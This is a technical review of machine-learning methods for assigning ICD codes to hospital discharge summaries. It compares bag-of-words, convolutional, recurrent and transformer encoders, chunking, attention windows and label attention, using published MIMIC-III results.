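A bag of words records how often each word occurs in a document, but not the order of the words. In the invented summary, "embolism" occurs once and "no" occurs twice, once to rule out the embolism and once in the "no recurrence" of the breast cancer. If the scan had found an embolism, almost the only change in the counts would be one "no" instead of two. These counts are usually classified with logistic regression, which learns a weight for each pair of word and code. For each code, it adds up the weights of the words in the document and converts the total into a probability.

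Averaging gives each word a vector, with similar vectors for words that people use in similar ways, and takes the mean. The order is still lost. If x₁, …, xₙ are the word vectors and w holds a code's weights, the code's score is

w·(x₁ + … + xₙ)/n = (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ)/n.

Each word adds a fixed amount wherever it appears, as in a bag of words. But similar words get similar weights, so what the model learns about "embolism" also applies to "embolus".

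A convolution with a window of four words can distinguish "showed no pulmonary embolism" from "showed acute pulmonary embolism". But if the doctor had written "no CT evidence of acute pulmonary embolism", the "no" would be outside any window that contained "pulmonary embolism".

A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a running vector, so it can carry the "no" forward over any number of words, although the influence of early words tends to fade as more text comes in. A transformer can use any other word in the same chunk directly when it computes the vector for "embolism". It can learn to use the "no" in this sentence and ignore the one in "no recurrence".

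### Averaging the words of a diagnosis

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2017) compared two of these encoders directly in *Towards Automated ICD Coding Using Deep Learning*. Their model predicted the top 50 codes in MIMIC-III from the diagnoses that doctors had listed under headings such as "discharge diagnosis", rather than from whole summaries. Software extracted these diagnoses beforehand, about five short descriptions per stay. The model used two LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. One built a vector for each word from its letters, and the other read the words of a description in order and produced a vector for the whole description. An attention step matched the descriptions to the codes.

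This model had a micro F1 of 53.2. When Shi and colleagues replaced the word-reading LSTM with a plain average of the word vectors and retrained, the score fell to 50.4.

The loss of 2.8 points is small, but word order is easy to do without in this input. For example, the description "Sepsis ruled out" names only one disease, so "ruled out" must refer to sepsis, and an average of the three word vectors can represent the negation almost as well as an LSTM can. In an average over a whole summary, the same two words could apply to any of a dozen conditions. The experiment therefore shows only that word order matters little within a short diagnosis that somebody has already separated from the rest of the text.

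In another test, they replaced the letter-reading LSTM with a single vector per word, starting from random values, and the model scored 50.8. Recognising words was therefore worth nearly as much as the 2.8 points gained by reading them in order. The letter-reading network had learned to place "pneumonia" close to "penumonia" and "pnuemonia", whereas a model with one vector per word has to learn each misspelling separately. Starting from word vectors pretrained on medical research papers raised the score to 52.8. Those vectors handled misspellings badly, so their benefit probably came from grouping related medical terms.

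### Simple encoders on whole summaries

Mullenbach and colleagues tested three simpler models on whole summaries as baselines for CAML: logistic regression on a bag of words, a plain convolutional network (CNN), and a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions (Bi-GRU). None of them had label attention. The last column of the table gives the share of each model's 15 highest-ranked codes that were correct on the full-code task.

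| Encoder | Top-50 micro F1 | Top-50 macro F1 | Full-code micro F1 | Full-code macro F1 | Correct among top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 53.3 | 47.7 | 27.2 | 1.1 | 41.1% |
| Convolutional | 62.5 | 57.6 | 41.9 | 4.2 | 44.3% |
| Recurrent | 54.9 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 3.8 | 44.5% |

On the top-50 task, the bag of words did as well as the LSTM model of Shi and colleagues, which scored 53.2 with a training set of the same size. The bag of words ignored word order and had no attention, but its input was the whole summary, while the LSTM model's was only the list of diagnoses. Seeing more of the text seems to have made up for a much cruder encoder.

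The convolutional network worked best with a window of four words. Each of its 500 filters learned to respond to some pattern of neighbouring words, and the network kept only each filter's strongest response across the summary, so it could detect that a pattern occurred but not where. It resembles the crude phrase detector from the invented example, except that it learns its phrases from data and can learn to distinguish "no pulmonary embolism" from "pulmonary embolism".

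The recurrent network could in principle carry information from the first page to the last, but it did no better than four-word windows on the full-code task and 7.6 points worse on the top-50 task. The top-50 result may understate how well it can perform, because Mullenbach and colleagues chose their neural networks' settings for the full-code task and reused them for the top 50 codes, adjusting only the learning rate. The top-50 task has about a sixth as many training summaries, and settings chosen for the larger set can easily make a network learn too little or memorise too much.

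### Was the bag of words badly tuned?

On the full-code task, the bag of words trails the convolutional network by 14.7 points of micro F1, but by just 3.2 percentage points in the last column of the table, which depends only on how a model ranks the codes. The smaller gap suggests that local word order may matter less than the F1 difference alone would indicate.

To see what this means for F1, suppose each model had simply assigned its 15 highest-ranked codes to every summary. A summary has 15.9 correct codes on average. The bag of words would get 0.411 × 15 = 6.2 of its 15 codes right, for a micro F1 of

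2 × 6.2 / (15 + 15.9) = 0.40.

The same calculation gives 0.43 for the convolutional network, close to the 0.419 that it actually scored. The bag of words scored only 0.272, so a very simple rule for choosing codes would have raised its F1 by about 13 points without any retraining. (The 15.9 is the training-set average. A somewhat different figure for the test set would move both scores in the same direction and hardly change the gap.)

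The threshold is probably the problem. A model can rank the right codes near the top but still miss most of them because it gives few of them a probability above 0.5. Mullenbach and colleagues ran an automatic search for good settings, but only for the neural networks, so poor tuning probably made the bag of words look much worse than it was, at least on common codes.

On MIMIC-II, an older and smaller version of the data, the simpler model beat both neural networks on one measure. Of its eight highest-ranked codes, 42.5% were correct, compared with 42.0% for the recurrent network and 38.8% for the convolutional one. Here too, the neural networks used settings chosen for MIMIC-III.

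The bag of words learned very little about the typical code, which in MIMIC-III is a rare one. On the full-code task, its macro AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 56.1, not far above guessing. The convolutional network scored 80.6.

The convolutional network may do better than logistic regression on rare codes because it shares what it learns about words across codes, rather than because it uses word order. With a vocabulary of about 52,000 words and nearly 9,000 codes, logistic regression has to learn more than 400 million separate weights, most of them for words and codes that hardly ever occur together. The network has about 10 million parameters, and all the codes use the same word vectors, which Mullenbach and colleagues pretrained on the summaries. A network with the same word vectors and a window of one word would distinguish between the two explanations, but the search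 for the best window only covered widths from two to ten.

### A plain convolutional network against BERT

The convolutional baseline was also better than it first seemed. Ji, Hölttä and Marttinen (2021), in *Does the magic of BERT apply to medical code assignment?*, retrained it with the same window, number of filters and learning rate, but kept the pretrained word vectors fixed and changed other details of the training. Micro F1 on the top-50 task rose from 62.5 to 67.1, well above CAML's 61.4 and about the same as the 67.0 of MultiResCNN, a more elaborate convolutional model with label attention. This gain of 4.6 points was larger than the loss Shi and colleagues saw when they gave up word order.

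The paper reports this as a new record for frequent codes, but LAAT, a recurrent model with label attention that was missing from the comparison, had already reached 71.5. The paper also concludes that BERT's "magic" does not apply to ICD coding. However, its best transformer, a version of PubMedBERT that encoded chunks and then related them to one another, had a slightly higher micro F1 (68.1) than the convolutional network, although its micro AUC was lower (90.8 against 93.1).

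The advantage also disappeared on the full-code task, which has thousands of mostly rare codes. The retrained network had been competitive on 50 common codes, but here it scored 36.5, which was 5.4 points below the original version and far below the best transformer's 47.0. Since the original version has the same architecture, some of the shortfall must come from training and not from the short window.

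Gao, Alawad and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Transformers on Clinical Text Classification*, reached a similar conclusion about BERT and proposed an explanation. They tried four ways of extending BERT to documents of several thousand words and compared the results with a word-level convolutional network and a hierarchical self-attention network, a smaller model that relates words within short stretches of text and then relates the stretches to one another. On MIMIC-III summaries and pathology reports from American cancer registries, BERT often failed to beat these simpler models.

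Gao and colleagues suspect that BERT's tokenizer and pretraining limit its performance on clinical documents. The tokenizer splits any word that is not on a fixed list into pieces, so BERT may have to combine several fragments to represent a drug name such as "diltiazem", whereas the convolutional network has one vector for the whole word. In pretraining, BERT learns to predict hidden words from the words around them. Gao and colleagues suggest that correct labels in such documents may depend more on finding a few key words or phrases than on understanding the meaning of whole sequences, in which case learning to interpret context would be of little use.

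This is the detector hypothesis, but BERT's weak results are not strong evidence for it. A model can do poorly because of how its builders adapted it to long text, regardless of what the task requires. Also, one of the simpler models that BERT failed to beat was designed to relate different parts of a document.

### Transformers catch up

Within a year, two groups showed that the adaptation had been a large part of the problem. In *BERT for Long Documents*, Afkanpour, Adeel and colleagues (2022) used a tiny two-layer BERT with no medical pretraining and encoded each summary in separate chunks of 512 word pieces. They said the key difference from the chunked models of Ji and colleagues was that they kept the vector of every word piece as input to label attention, rather than just one vector per chunk.

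On the full-code task, this small transformer had a micro F1 of 56.8 when it read up to 8,192 word pieces, compared with 54.7 for a retrained CAML, which read up to 2,500 words. With a limit of 4,096 word pieces, or roughly 3,000 words, the transformer scored 55.1, and with 2,048 it scored 50.4. It was ahead only when it could read more of the text than CAML, and this greater coverage could explain most of its lead.

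The model's success also doesn't show that short cues are insufficient. Afkanpour and colleagues conjecture that short snippets are often enough to assign the right code.

PLM-ICD did better still, with a full-code micro F1 of 59.8, compared with 58.9 for EffectiveCAN, the best earlier convolutional model in the comparison, and 57.5 for LAAT. Huang and colleagues averaged three training runs, whose scores varied by about 0.3 points, so the 0.9-point lead over EffectiveCAN is probably real. But it is small, and EffectiveCAN was slightly ahead on macro F1, with 10.6 against 10.4. All of these models used label attention, and among such models, replacing a good convolutional encoder with a far larger pretrained transformer seems to add about one point of micro F1.

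The transformer's small gain depended on medical pretraining. When Huang and colleagues replaced its encoder with RoBERTa, a similar transformer pretrained on general text, micro F1 fell to 54.2, about the same as CAML and well below LAAT.

### Better context or better vocabulary?

Pretraining on medical text can help in at least two ways. The network may get better at interpreting phrases in context, such as by distinguishing a past illness from a present one. Or it may just learn word associations, such as which abbreviations and drug names go with which diseases. Only the first benefit would suggest that coding requires much understanding of sentences.

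Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that vocabulary plays a role. They tested four medical transformers and measured how many pieces each tokenizer split a word into on average.

| Pretrained encoder | Source of its word list | Pieces per word | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-PM | Biomedical text | 1.35 | 59.8 | 10.4 |
| PubMedBERT | Biomedical text | 1.41 | 59.5 | 9.2 |
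| BioBERT | General text | 1.60 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| ClinicalBERT | General text | 1.60 | 57.8 | 8.8 |

The two encoders with a biomedical vocabulary scored nearly two points higher in micro F1 than the two that inherited BERT's general vocabulary, which supports Gao and colleagues' complaint about tokenization. ClinicalBERT came last even though its pretraining included the MIMIC notes. Pretraining on this hospital's notes seems to have helped less than a vocabulary of whole medical words.

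This comparison is inconclusive, though, because the four models also differ in their pretraining text. The encoders with medical word lists also read more of the longest summaries, because they split words into fewer pieces and PLM-ICD reads at most 3,072 pieces of each summary. That limit is about 2,280 words at 1.35 pieces per word, but only 1,920 at 1.60. Some of these encoders' advantage could again come from coverage.

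About two of the 5.6 points that PLM-ICD gained over general RoBERTa are therefore associated with the word list. The remaining three or four are associated with pretraining on medical text, and the experiment doesn't show whether they reflect knowledge of words or better use of context. This split is rough, because RoBERTa and BERT differ in more than their word lists.

*Predicting Clinical Events Based on Raw Text* gives the usual view that a transformer performs best when it is pretrained on text from the same field as its task. Ji and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with such a simple account. On the top-50 task with a simple classifier, all six of their medical transformers beat general BERT, by between 3 and 8 points. The best was SapBERT, which has extra training in matching different names for the same medical concept, a form of vocabulary knowledge. But with label attention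 PubMedBERT overtook SapBERT, and on the full-code task two of the six medical models did worse than general BERT. Ji and colleagues also report both 50.8 and 54.2 as the top-50 score of what appears to be the same general BERT model, so differences of a few points may be due to chance or to training details.

The same caution applies to PLM-ICD. When Huang and colleagues lowered its learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.00002, micro F1 dropped by about three points. Keeping the rate constant throughout training lowered it by about four. With either change, PLM-ICD would have scored below EffectiveCAN, reversing the conclusion about transformers and convolution.

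PLM-ICD's chunks are only 128 word pieces long (about 95 words), so if better use of context explains part of its lead, that context is nearby.

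## Limiting how far apart words can influence each other

PLM-ICD reads up to 3,072 word pieces of a summary, but its encoder lets words influence each other only within chunks of 128. Researchers measure the effect of such a limit by varying the distance over which words can interact while keeping the amount of text the model reads the same, so that a change in the score reflects only the distance.

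### Windows and chunks

In each layer of a transformer, every word piece gets a new vector, built from the vectors of the word pieces it connects to. An ordinary transformer connects every word piece to every other. A text of 4,096 word pieces has 4,096², or about 16.8 million, connections per layer, so long documents take a lot of computation to process.

A local attention window connects each word piece only to those near it. With a window of 512, each word piece connects to 256 others on either side, which cuts the total number of connections to about 2.1 million. A window of 32 cuts it to about 131,000. Each word piece is at the centre of its own window, so neighbouring windows overlap and information can pass from one to the next through successive layers.

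The alternative is to encode separate chunks, as PLM-ICD does. Adding layers doesn't let words influence each other across chunks, because no layer connects them. If a cut splits a phrase, so that one chunk ends with "no evidence of" and the next begins with "pneumonia", the encoder can't apply the negation to the disease. Some designs add a second network to relate the encoded chunks to one another, but PLM-ICD uses only label attention after the encoder.

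### Shrinking the window

Dai and colleagues varied Longformer's window size on the top-50 task. They first pretrained the model further on MIMIC-III text, and it read up to 4,096 word pieces in every run. They trained each version five times and averaged its scores on the development set, the summaries reserved for choosing settings. The two middle columns of the table follow from the window size and Longformer's 12 layers.

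| Window (word pieces) | Reach on each side in one layer | Reach on each side through 12 layers | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 192 | 67.9 | 59.6 |
| 64 | 32 | 384 | 68.1 | 60.3 |
| 128 | 64 | 768 | 68.3 | 60.5 |
| 256 | 128 | 1,536 | 68.4 | 60.7 |
| 512 | 256 | 3,072 | 68.5 | 60.8 |

Cutting the window to a sixteenth of its size lowered micro F1 by 0.6 points and macro F1 by 1.2 points. Micro F1 had a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.3 points between training runs, so any single step in the table is weak evidence. But the scores rise with every increase in window size, so the overall difference is probably real. It is still much smaller than the effect of how much of the document the model reads. Before the extra pretraining, the same model lost 11.8 points of micro F1 when it read 512 word pieces instead of 4,096.

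Dai and colleagues had expected something like this. Longformer's creators had noticed that many tasks on long texts don't require reasoning over the whole of them. Even in a dataset about matching expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "the tablet" and "diltiazem", the matches were usually close together.

### What a narrow window still lets through

The smallest window connects each word piece to only 16 others on either side, but the reach grows with every layer. After the first layer, a word's vector can contain information from 16 positions away. In the second layer, the word connects to a neighbour 16 positions away, whose own vector already contains information from 16 positions further on. After all 12 layers, the reach is

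12 × 16 = 192

word pieces in each direction. Together with the word itself, that is a stretch of 385 word pieces, or about 17% of the average training summary.

This is the farthest the windows let information travel, and using the full distance is difficult. If "diltiazem" comes 100 word pieces before "the tablet", information moving 16 positions per layer needs seven layers to get from one to the other, and the words in between must carry it along with their own. With a window of 512, it needs only one layer. The narrow window makes such a link harder to learn, but still possible. If the two are 1,000 word pieces apart, the narrow windows can't link them.

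Longformer can also link distant words through a global token, a special token at the start of the text that connects to every position in both directions. In one layer, this token can take in information from "diltiazem" on the first page, and in the next it can pass that information to "the tablet" on the last page. Any two words are therefore at most two steps apart, whatever the window size. But the token's single vector has to hold this information along with whatever the rest of the summary contributes. Dai and colleagues couldn't test the windows without this token, because their model predicted the codes from its final vector.

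The researchers also tried adding more global tokens, which should have helped if a single vector were too small for all the useful links between distant passages. With 8 global tokens spread evenly through the text, micro F1 stayed at 68.2, and with 64 it was 67.9, a difference within the normal variation between runs. They then tried giving global connections to the most informative words in each summary, chosen by a standard measure that favours words frequent in one document but rare in others. This lowered the score to 66.9 with 8 tokens and 66.2 with 64. The positions of these words change from one summary to the next, which may have made the extra connections hard to learn.

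Either the top 50 codes involve few links between distant passages, or Longformer didn't learn to use those links. The second is plausible with about 8,000 training summaries, because nothing in the training data marks which passages belong together.

### Longer chunks made coding worse

In another model, Dai and colleagues split each summary into equal chunks, which worked better than splitting at paragraph breaks. A transformer encoded each chunk as one vector. Two more transformer layers then processed these vectors together, so information could pass between chunks only in condensed form.

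They varied the chunk length and also tried overlapping chunks, in which the first quarter of each chunk repeats the end of the previous one. They ran the same test on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, where the model reads the facts of a case and predicts which articles of the human rights convention the state allegedly violated. The two datasets are similar in size and document length. The table gives micro F1 on the development sets.

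| Chunk length (word pieces) | Summaries, no overlap | Summaries, overlap | Legal cases, no overlap | Legal cases, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| 128 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 80.8 | 81.2 |
| 256 | 67.6 | 68.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| 512 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 81.7 | 81.4 |

Without overlap, increasing the context from 64 to 512 word pieces raised the score on legal cases by 2.0 points and lowered it on discharge summaries by 1.2 points. The gain on legal cases shows that the experiment can detect a benefit from longer context, but none appeared for ICD coding.

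But the harm probably came from having fewer vectors rather than from the longer context itself. A summary of 4,096 word pieces gives 64 vectors when the chunks are 64 long, but only 8 when they are 512 long. Each of those 8 vectors has to hold the information about every diagnosis in several hundred words. The legal cases have less to fit in, because they average only 1.5 of ten possible labels, while the summaries have about six of the 50 codes each. PLM-ICD avoids this problem because it keeps the vector of every word piece.

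Overlap raised the scores on summaries by 0.5 to 0.8 points, about as much as scores varied across all the window sizes in Longformer. Some of the improvement may come from the extra chunks, and so extra vectors, that overlap produces. Overlap also repairs phrases that a cut has split, but that can't easily explain the gain at 512, where a long summary has only seven cuts.

In *An Exploration of Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Efficient Long Document Classification*, Chalkidis, Dai and colleagues (2022) compared two models that used chunks of 128 word pieces and had four layers relating the chunks to one another. In one model, these layers came last and started from random values. In the other, they alternated with the layers that encode the chunks, and the researchers pretrained the whole network together.

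On multiple-choice questions about long articles and books, the first model scored 25.1 and the second 39.2. Each question had four options, so the first model did no better than guessing. On discharge summaries, they scored 78.8 and 78.9, so the model that had failed to learn to answer questions about long texts was just as good at coding. However, the coding task was easy, because the models predicted only 19 broad groups of ICD-9 codes, such as diseases of the circulatory system, and a summary usually contains many clues to each group.

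### One mention should be enough

Gomes, Coutinho and Martins (2024), in *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label Embeddings*, built a model on the assumption that a single mention should be enough to justify a code. Their encoder was GatorTron, a transformer pretrained largely on hospital notes. They split each summary into chunks of 512 word pieces, with neighbouring chunks sharing 255, and scored every code separately in each chunk. They then used each code's highest chunk score as its score for the whole document.

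If z₁, z₂, …, z_C are the scores of one code in the C chunks, then

probability = sigmoid(max(z₁, z₂, …, z_C)).

The sigmoid rises with its input, so this equals the highest probability that any chunk gives the code. With a threshold of 0.5, the model assigns a code if any single chunk's probability for it meets the threshold.

For comparison, they converted GatorTron into a Longformer with a window of 512, which could read 8,192 word pieces at once. They tested both versions with and without label attention that searches the text for several synonyms of each code's name. The larger task in the table is a cleaned version of MIMIC-III with 3,681 codes.

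| Model | Top-50 micro F1 | Top-50 macro F1 | 3,681 codes, micro F1 | 3,681 codes, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 512 word pieces only | 56.1 | 49.1 | 44.5 | 11.0 |
| Longformer | 61.5 | 54.8 | 48.6 | 12.9 |
| Chunks | 70.0 | 65.5 | 52.1 | 16.9 |
| Longformer with label attention | 73.9 | 70.3 | 60.9 | 28.0 |
| Chunks with label attention | 73.9 | 70.4 | 60.3 | 30.5 |

Without label attention, the chunk model scored 8.5 points of micro F1 higher than Longformer on the top-50 task. The gap arose because Longformer had to condense the entire summary into one vector before making 50 decisions, while the chunk model had a vector for each chunk, or nine for a typical summary of 2,500 word pieces. Once label attention gave both models access to evidence from individual words, they scored the same, which suggests that processing the whole document together did no harm.

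The tie at 73.9 is the more useful result. The chunk model matched Longformer, which could relate statements anywhere in the summary, even though it had no second network or global token to relate statements in different chunks. This is a stricter test than shrinking Longformer's window, because information has no other route between chunks. The chunk model could still use more than very short phrases, since neighbouring chunks share 255 word pieces and any two word pieces up to 255 apart therefore appear together in at least one chunk.

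On the larger task, Longformer was 0.6 points ahead in micro F1 and 2.5 points behind in macro F1. Gomes and colleagues don't report the variation between training runs, so the first difference may be chance. The second is less likely to be, and it goes against the idea that rare codes depend on distant context.

Chunks may help with rare codes because label attention divides its weight among all the positions it covers, so the decisive word gets a larger share in a chunk than in a whole document. Suppose a model has seen few examples of a disease and gives its name a relevance score of only 6 and every other word piece a score of 0. In a document of 2,500 word pieces, the name gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 2,499), or 14% of the weight. In a chunk of 512, it gets 44%.

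Taking the maximum also has a drawback, because each additional chunk is another opportunity for a false alarm. If each of nine chunks had an independent 2% chance of wrongly triggering a code, the chance for the whole document would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. Training counteracts this by pushing the scores down, but Gomes and colleagues suspect that the rule still makes probabilities too high. With label attention on the larger task, the chunk model's average calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies, was about 11% higher than Longformer's.

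### The maximum rule and the invented summary

The six sentences of the invented summary would all fit in one chunk, but in a real summary they could be hundreds of words apart. The table therefore shows what the maximum rule allows if no two of them share a chunk and the encoder interprets each chunk as well as possible.

| Correct decision | Can the maximum rule reach it? |
|---|---|
| Assign I48.91, atrial fibrillation | Yes, from the diagnosis alone |
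| Don't assign I26.99, pulmonary embolism | Yes, because "no" is in the same chunk |
| Assign Z85.3, history of breast cancer, and not C50.919 | Yes, because the year and "no recurrence" are in the same chunk |
| Don't assign E03.9, hypothyroidism, from levothyroxine | Yes, if training hasn't tied the drug to the code |
| Assign L27.0, widespread rash due to a drug | Yes, because the sentence calls the rash a reaction to a tablet |
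| Assign T46.1X5A, adverse effect of a calcium-channel blocker | No, because the reaction and the drug's name are in different chunks |

The model could assign the last code only if a single chunk triggered it. If the chunk about the rash triggered it, the model would code every reaction to an unnamed tablet as a reaction to a calcium-channel blocker. If the chunk that names diltiazem triggered it, the model would assign the code to every patient on diltiazem.

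The rule also means that a low score in one chunk can't cancel a high score in another. If the admission note listed "probable pulmonary embolism" and the scan ruled it out three pages later, the first chunk could still trigger I26.99. If an old problem list included "breast cancer" without a date, that chunk could also trigger a cancer code. A human coder would use the later or more specific statement.

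Combination codes such as I11.0, which requires both hypertension and heart failure, cause a similar difficulty. If the two conditions are mentioned in different chunks, the model uses the higher of the two chunk scores, so a model that assigns I11.0 when both are present will also assign it when only one of them is.

PLM-ICD can do better here, even though it also encodes chunks separately, because its label attention covers all the chunks together. Suppose each of the two diseases gets a weight of 2 and a score of +1, and the rest of the summary gets a total weight of 3 and a score of −1. With only one disease present, the weighted average is (2 − 3) / 5 = −0.20, so the model doesn't assign the code. With both present, the average is (4 − 3) / 7 = +0.14, so the model assigns it.

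The same arithmetic could give T46.1X5A to any patient who takes diltiazem and has a drug reaction. That would be right for the woman in the example but wrong for a patient on diltiazem whose rash came from penicillin, because adding up the two cues doesn't show whether one caused the other. So a benchmark on which chunked models score well may still contain codes that need facts from several places, as long as adding up those facts is usually enough.

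### Recent models with and without chunks

Chunking began as a way around the limit of 512 word pieces in ordinary transformers. *Clinical ModernBERT* (2025) and *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025) describe newer transformers for medical text that accept 8,192 word pieces, enough to process most discharge summaries in a single pass.

Many coding models still split the text into chunks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Knowledge Injection Framework for ICD Coding*, encoded chunks separately in their model GKI-ICD and focused on training it to use the names, synonyms and hierarchy of the codes. *Enhancing Rare Codes via Probability-Biased Directed Graph Attention for Long-Tail ICD Coding* (2025) divides the text similarly for GatorTron. Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman (2026) also do this in *CoLa-ICD*, and write that a code often rests on "only a few localized, semantically dense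 cues".

The strongest recent competitor that reads the text in one piece is *ACE-ICD* (Le, Haddadan and Thieu, 2025), which builds on KEPT, an earlier model based on Longformer. KEPT's input is a list of code names, each followed by a blank, and then up to 8,192 word pieces of text including the summary. The model fills in each blank with "yes" or "no". Thousands of code names wouldn't fit, so on the full-code task an older recurrent model first picks the 300 most likely codes, and KEPT processes them 50 at a time. The table gives results on the full-code task in MIMIC-III.

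| Model | How it reads the summary | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GKI-ICD | Separate chunks | 61.2 | 12.3 |
| KEPT, as retrained by Le and colleagues | Together | 61.5 | 12.9 |
| ACE-ICD | Together | 62.7 | 13.2 |
| CoLa-ICD | Separate chunks | 62.1 | 13.5 |

ACE-ICD is 0.6 points ahead of CoLa-ICD in micro F1 and 0.3 points behind in macro F1, so reading everything together hasn't produced a clear lead. Because the models also differ in their pretraining, their use of code names and much else, these small gaps are weak evidence about the effect of chunks.

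In the top-50 results, ACE-ICD scored 75.0 in micro F1, and the chunked model, GKI-ICD, scored 73.5. The retrained KEPT also scored 73.5, even though it reads the text together, as ACE-ICD does. Le and colleagues gained 1.5 points over KEPT by changing the training, so ACE-ICD's equal lead over GKI-ICD may also come from training rather than from reading the text together.

They had a large language model write out the abbreviations in each training summary, and trained the coding model to give consistent predictions for the original and expanded versions. Consistency training without the expanded abbreviations raised the score from 73.5 to 74.7, and adding the expansions brought it to 75.0. CoLa-ICD's gains also came from the synonyms and other terms that Cheng and colleagues supplied for each code. Without them, its full-code micro F1 fell from 62.1 to 58.8.

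Le and colleagues give the example of an 86-year-old man who came in for a knee replacement and also had a suspected urinary tract infection. KEPT missed the code for the infection, although it could process the whole summary at once. The only evidence was the abbreviation "uti", which ACE-ICD recognised.

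## Removing label attention

Gomes and colleagues' chunk model beat Longformer by 8.5 points of micro F1 without label attention, but the two models tied with it. Since label attention has such a large effect, it might be what lets a coding model combine the parts of a document, or it might just help the model find the right phrase. Researchers test this by replacing label attention with something simpler and retraining the model.

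### One vector for every code

Label attention averages the encoder's position vectors with different weights for each code. Without it, the model has to condense all the positions into a single vector and use that vector for every code. It can average the position vectors, take the largest value of each entry across all positions, or use the vector of a special summary token, such as Longformer's global token.

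Suppose a summary has 2,000 words, and one entry in each word's vector measures how strongly the text at that point indicates a heart attack. At the decisive phrase, which for simplicity takes up one position, the entry is 10. Everywhere else it varies randomly around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The phrase adds only

10 / 2,000 = 0.005

to the average. The random values alone make the average vary with a standard deviation of 1/√2,000, or 0.022, which is over four times as much. Giving the average a large weight in the classifier doesn't help, because that enlarges the noise by the same factor.

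The maximum, by contrast, is 10. In a summary without the phrase, the largest of 2,000 such random values would typically be about 3.4, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. Label attention does about as well as the maximum if it has learned to find the phrase, because it can give that position over 90% of the weight.

Averaging works better when the encoder spreads the evidence across many vectors. If a recurrent network carries the heart attack signal at full strength through the next 49 vectors, the phrase adds 0.25 to the average, far more than the noise.

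Another weakness of taking the maximum is that all the codes must share the same few numbers. The convolutional baseline that Mullenbach and colleagues compared with CAML reduces a summary to 500 numbers, one for each filter, and uses them to predict 8,922 codes. CAML has only 50 filters but builds a separate vector for each code, for a total of about 446,000 numbers. The maxima can also come from different places in the summary, so the shared vector doesn't show whether two patterns occurred together.

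The transformer's own attention sets how much each word contributes to a summary token, so the token isn't a plain average. But all the codes still share this one vector.

### Scores with and without label attention

Several groups have compared models with and without label attention. In place of label attention, Mullenbach and colleagues used the maximum, Michalopoulos and colleagues used BigBird's summary token, and Dai and colleagues used the summary token in Longformer and the maximum over chunk vectors in their chunk model. Feucht, Wu and colleagues (2021) also tested Longformer in *Description-based Label Attention Classifier for Explainable ICD-9 Classification*, with label attention that starts from the codes' official descriptions. Each pair in the table gives the score without label attention, then the score with it.

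| Model | Codes | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML, MIMIC-III | 8,922 | 41.9 → 53.9 | 4.2 → 8.8 |
| CAML, MIMIC-II | 5,031 | 33.2 → 44.2 | 3.0 → 4.8 |
| CAML, MIMIC-III | 50 | 62.5 → 61.4 | 57.6 → 53.2 |
| BigBird | 50 | 64.8 → 67.8 | 55.2 → 60.2 |
| Longformer, Dai and colleagues | 50 | 68.1 → 69.2 | 60.0 → 62.2 |
| Chunk model, Dai and colleagues | 50 | 68.5 → 70.3 | 61.8 → 64.2 |
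| Longformer, Feucht and colleagues | 50 | 58 → 62 | 48 → 52 |

Label attention adds 12 points to CAML's micro F1 on the full-code task and seems to lower its score slightly on the top-50 task. However, CAML also differs from the network without label attention in its number of filters, window width and learning rate. Mullenbach and colleagues chose most of these settings on the full-code task. They suspect that CAML's settings suit larger datasets, and they expect that tuning on the top-50 data would have raised its scores. *Parameter Selection* (2021) points out that most later papers copied both top-50 results as baselines.

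The full-code gain is more convincing. The share of correct codes among the 15 highest-ranked also rose, from 44.3% to 56.1%, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't explain the gain. The gain was nearly as large on MIMIC-II, even though that dataset has less than half as many training summaries and Mullenbach and colleagues reused the MIMIC-III settings for it. A lack of training data therefore can't be the only reason label attention failed to help with 50 codes. The number of codes probably matters too.

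Label attention added 1.1 to 4 points of micro F1 to the transformers on the top-50 task, except for Gomes and colleagues' Longformer, which gained 12.4. The complete ICDBigBird model scored 69.6, 1.8 points higher than BigBird with ordinary label attention, because its attention also uses information about which codes tend to occur together.

Macro F1 usually rose more than micro F1, which suggests that even among the 50 most frequent codes, the less common ones gained more. A shared vector may mostly represent evidence for the common codes, because they provide most of the training signal. Label attention gives each rarer code its own weights for finding evidence, but learning those weights still takes examples. Rarer codes often have too few, as CAML's macro F1 of 8.8 on the full-code task shows.

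On the European human rights cases, which have only ten labels, Dai and colleagues found that label attention raised micro F1 by 0.4 points in Longformer and 0.1 in the chunk model. This fits the idea that label attention matters less when there are few labels. But macro F1 rose by about two points in both models, much as it did on discharge summaries, although these scores varied more between training runs.

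The form of label attention can matter as much as having it at all. Vu, Nguyen and Nguyen (2020), in *A Label Attention Model for ICD Coding from Clinical Text*, introduced LAAT, a recurrent network whose label attention passes each position vector through an extra layer before computing its relevance. When they replaced this with CAML's simpler version, micro F1 on the full-code validation set fell from 58.1 to 43.8, only slightly above the 41.7 that Mullenbach and colleagues' recurrent network scored on the test set without label attention. The extra layer made little difference to CAML's convolutional network, which scored 52.9 with LAAT's attention, about the same as with its own.

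### Averaging ten chunks

Liu, Perez-Concha and colleagues compared averaging and the maximum within the same model, HiLAT, in *Hierarchical Label-wise Attention Transformer Model for Explainable ICD Coding* (2022). HiLAT splits each summary into ten chunks of 510 word pieces and encodes them separately. Label attention within each chunk produces one vector per code, and a second attention layer weights the ten chunk vectors for that code. Liu and colleagues replaced only this second layer with averaging or the maximum, so every code kept its own vectors. The table gives results on the top-50 task.

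| How HiLAT combines the ten chunk vectors | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 73.5 | 69.0 |
| Maximum of each entry | 72.8 | 67.3 |
| Joining them end to end | 70.1 | 64.0 |
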